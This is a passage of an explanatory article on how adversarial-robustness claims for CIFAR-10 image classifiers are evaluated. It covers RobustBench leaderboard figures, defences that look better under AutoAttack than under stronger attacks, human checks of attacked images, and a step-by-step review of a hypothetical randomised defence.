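Defence B is better at the smaller budget and useless at the larger one. Averaging over all budgets favours A, whose mean distance is 7/255 against B's 4.8/255, but that is a poor reason to choose A if real attackers can change pixels by only 4/255. The curve of accuracy against ε shows both facts.

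Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of defences can also change with the number of attack iterations. Extra iterations only improve the search, so the evaluator should keep running the attack until the curves for both defences level off, and then rank the defences.

### RobustBench in 2026

As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues achieved it with a large adversarially trained network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The next four entries have 73.10%, 71.59%, 71.07% and 70.69%. The top entry had 65.87% on an early version of the site from about 2020, titled *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. The record has risen by about eight points in more than five years.

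The fourth and fifth entries differ by 38 images. If exactly one of the two networks is correct on 1,000 of the images, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 32, so their order means little. If this happens on only 200 images, the typical chance difference is about 14, and the order is more credible.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test but ranks networks by their lowest known accuracy under any valid attack. Three entries show why, each adding a component to a trained network that is also ranked separately on the leaderboard.

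| Added component | Original network | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-placed network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A block based on differential equations | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three components seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under stronger attacks each modified network did worse than its original. For MeanSparse, which removes small variations from the signals inside the network, the stronger attack was APGD with BPDA. For the differential-equation block, adding images that APGD had computed on the original network was enough. No evidence remains that any of these components makes its network more robust.

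Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. Their robust accuracy is higher than that of the leader on the April 2026 leaderboard, which does not include their network. They trained it with TRADES and added no component that obviously blocks gradients, so AutoAttack is probably a better test of it than of MeanSparse. Still, 74.97% is an upper limit from one set of attacks, and the lead of 1.3 points is small enough that a stronger attack could remove it.

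### Attacked images that also fool people

A robustness test assumes that an altered image keeps its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

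By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had made the image look like that class. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy on the attacked test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. They also trained many networks of different sizes, on different amounts and qualities of data, and extrapolated the results. The extrapolation also levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips.

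The practical ceiling at this budget is therefore probably below 100%. If an attack makes a horse look convincingly like a deer, a network that labels the image "deer" is marked wrong even though the label is reasonable. A claim of 95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would deserve suspicion because it would exceed the estimate for people.

However, the 90% limit is approximate. All three human raters belonged to the research team. The attack also targeted only one network, and attacks on another would spoil different images. The raters' accuracy could have been even lower on images designed to fool them rather than the network.

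Bartoldson and colleagues also propose removing invalid images from the test, which raises their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The adjusted figure is useful for estimating how many of the network's errors are reasonable, but it would be unfair in a ranking because they reviewed only images that their own network got wrong. As with the smoothing filters, choosing test images by one system's results favours that system. A fairer test would have independent raters check attacked images from several networks, including those that the networks classify correctly.

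### Reviewing a claim of 62%

A hypothetical paper adds random noise inside a CIFAR-10 network and reports 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. That would put it 25th on the April 2026 leaderboard. But RobustBench generally excludes randomised defences unless they come with a proof. Its project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, explains that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. A reviewer should therefore ask for the following, in this order:

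1. **The full threat model.** The paper should state the distance measure, whether the defence answers once or takes a vote, and how many attempts the attacker gets. With five attempts, the 62% could fall as low as 9% if every image has the same independent chance of surviving each one, or stay at 62% if the same images always survive.

2. **Clean accuracy, and the result of the same attack with the noise switched off.** If the network already has 60% robust accuracy without noise, the noise adds at most two points to the claim. If it has 5%, nearly all the claimed robustness depends on the noise, and the later requests matter more.

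3. **The version of AutoAttack and any warnings it printed.** AutoAttack can flag results that may overestimate robustness. If the authors used the standard version, which does not average gradients over random draws, 62% says little about this defence. The version for randomised defences would be a better starting point, though still not an adaptive attack.

4. **An attack with the noise fixed to a single draw.** Carlini and colleagues recommend this test, followed by gradually restoring the randomness. If accuracy drops sharply with fixed noise, the randomness was probably disrupting the attack. If it hardly changes, the noise is not what stops the attack, and the reviewer should ask for a planted-example test to find out whether the attack works at all.

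5. **An adaptive attack on the full defence.** It should average gradients over the noise and include images computed on the network without noise. If accuracy falls to 30%, that figure replaces 62%. If it stays near 60% after several different attacks, the original claim becomes much more credible.

6. **The attacked images, the result for each image, the code and the trained network.** The reviewer can then check the attacked images independently and combine the attacks. Combining them may lower the accuracy, while removing invalid attacks may raise it. Without the code, checking takes much longer. Carlini and colleagues mention that one re-evaluation of published defences took five times as long to rebuild them as to attack them.

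7. **The number of test images and training runs.** With 1,000 images, the standard error at 62% is 1.5 points. That is too small to rescue a claim that an adaptive attack has reduced to 30%, but large enough to cast doubt on a two-point lead over another defence.

8. **A certified accuracy, if the defence allows one.** A certified accuracy of 40% for the same threat model would guarantee that no later attack could bring accuracy on those images below 40%, apart from the stated chance of error. Without a proof, there is no lower limit above zero.

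Suppose a network with added noise keeps 48% accuracy on 1,000 images under the adaptive attack, and the same network without noise keeps 46%. The paper can claim a robust accuracy of at most 48% on those images, with a standard error of 1.6 points as an estimate for images in general. The evidence that the noise helps is a difference of 20 images. To show that this difference isn't chance, the paper would need the results for each image and probably more training runs.
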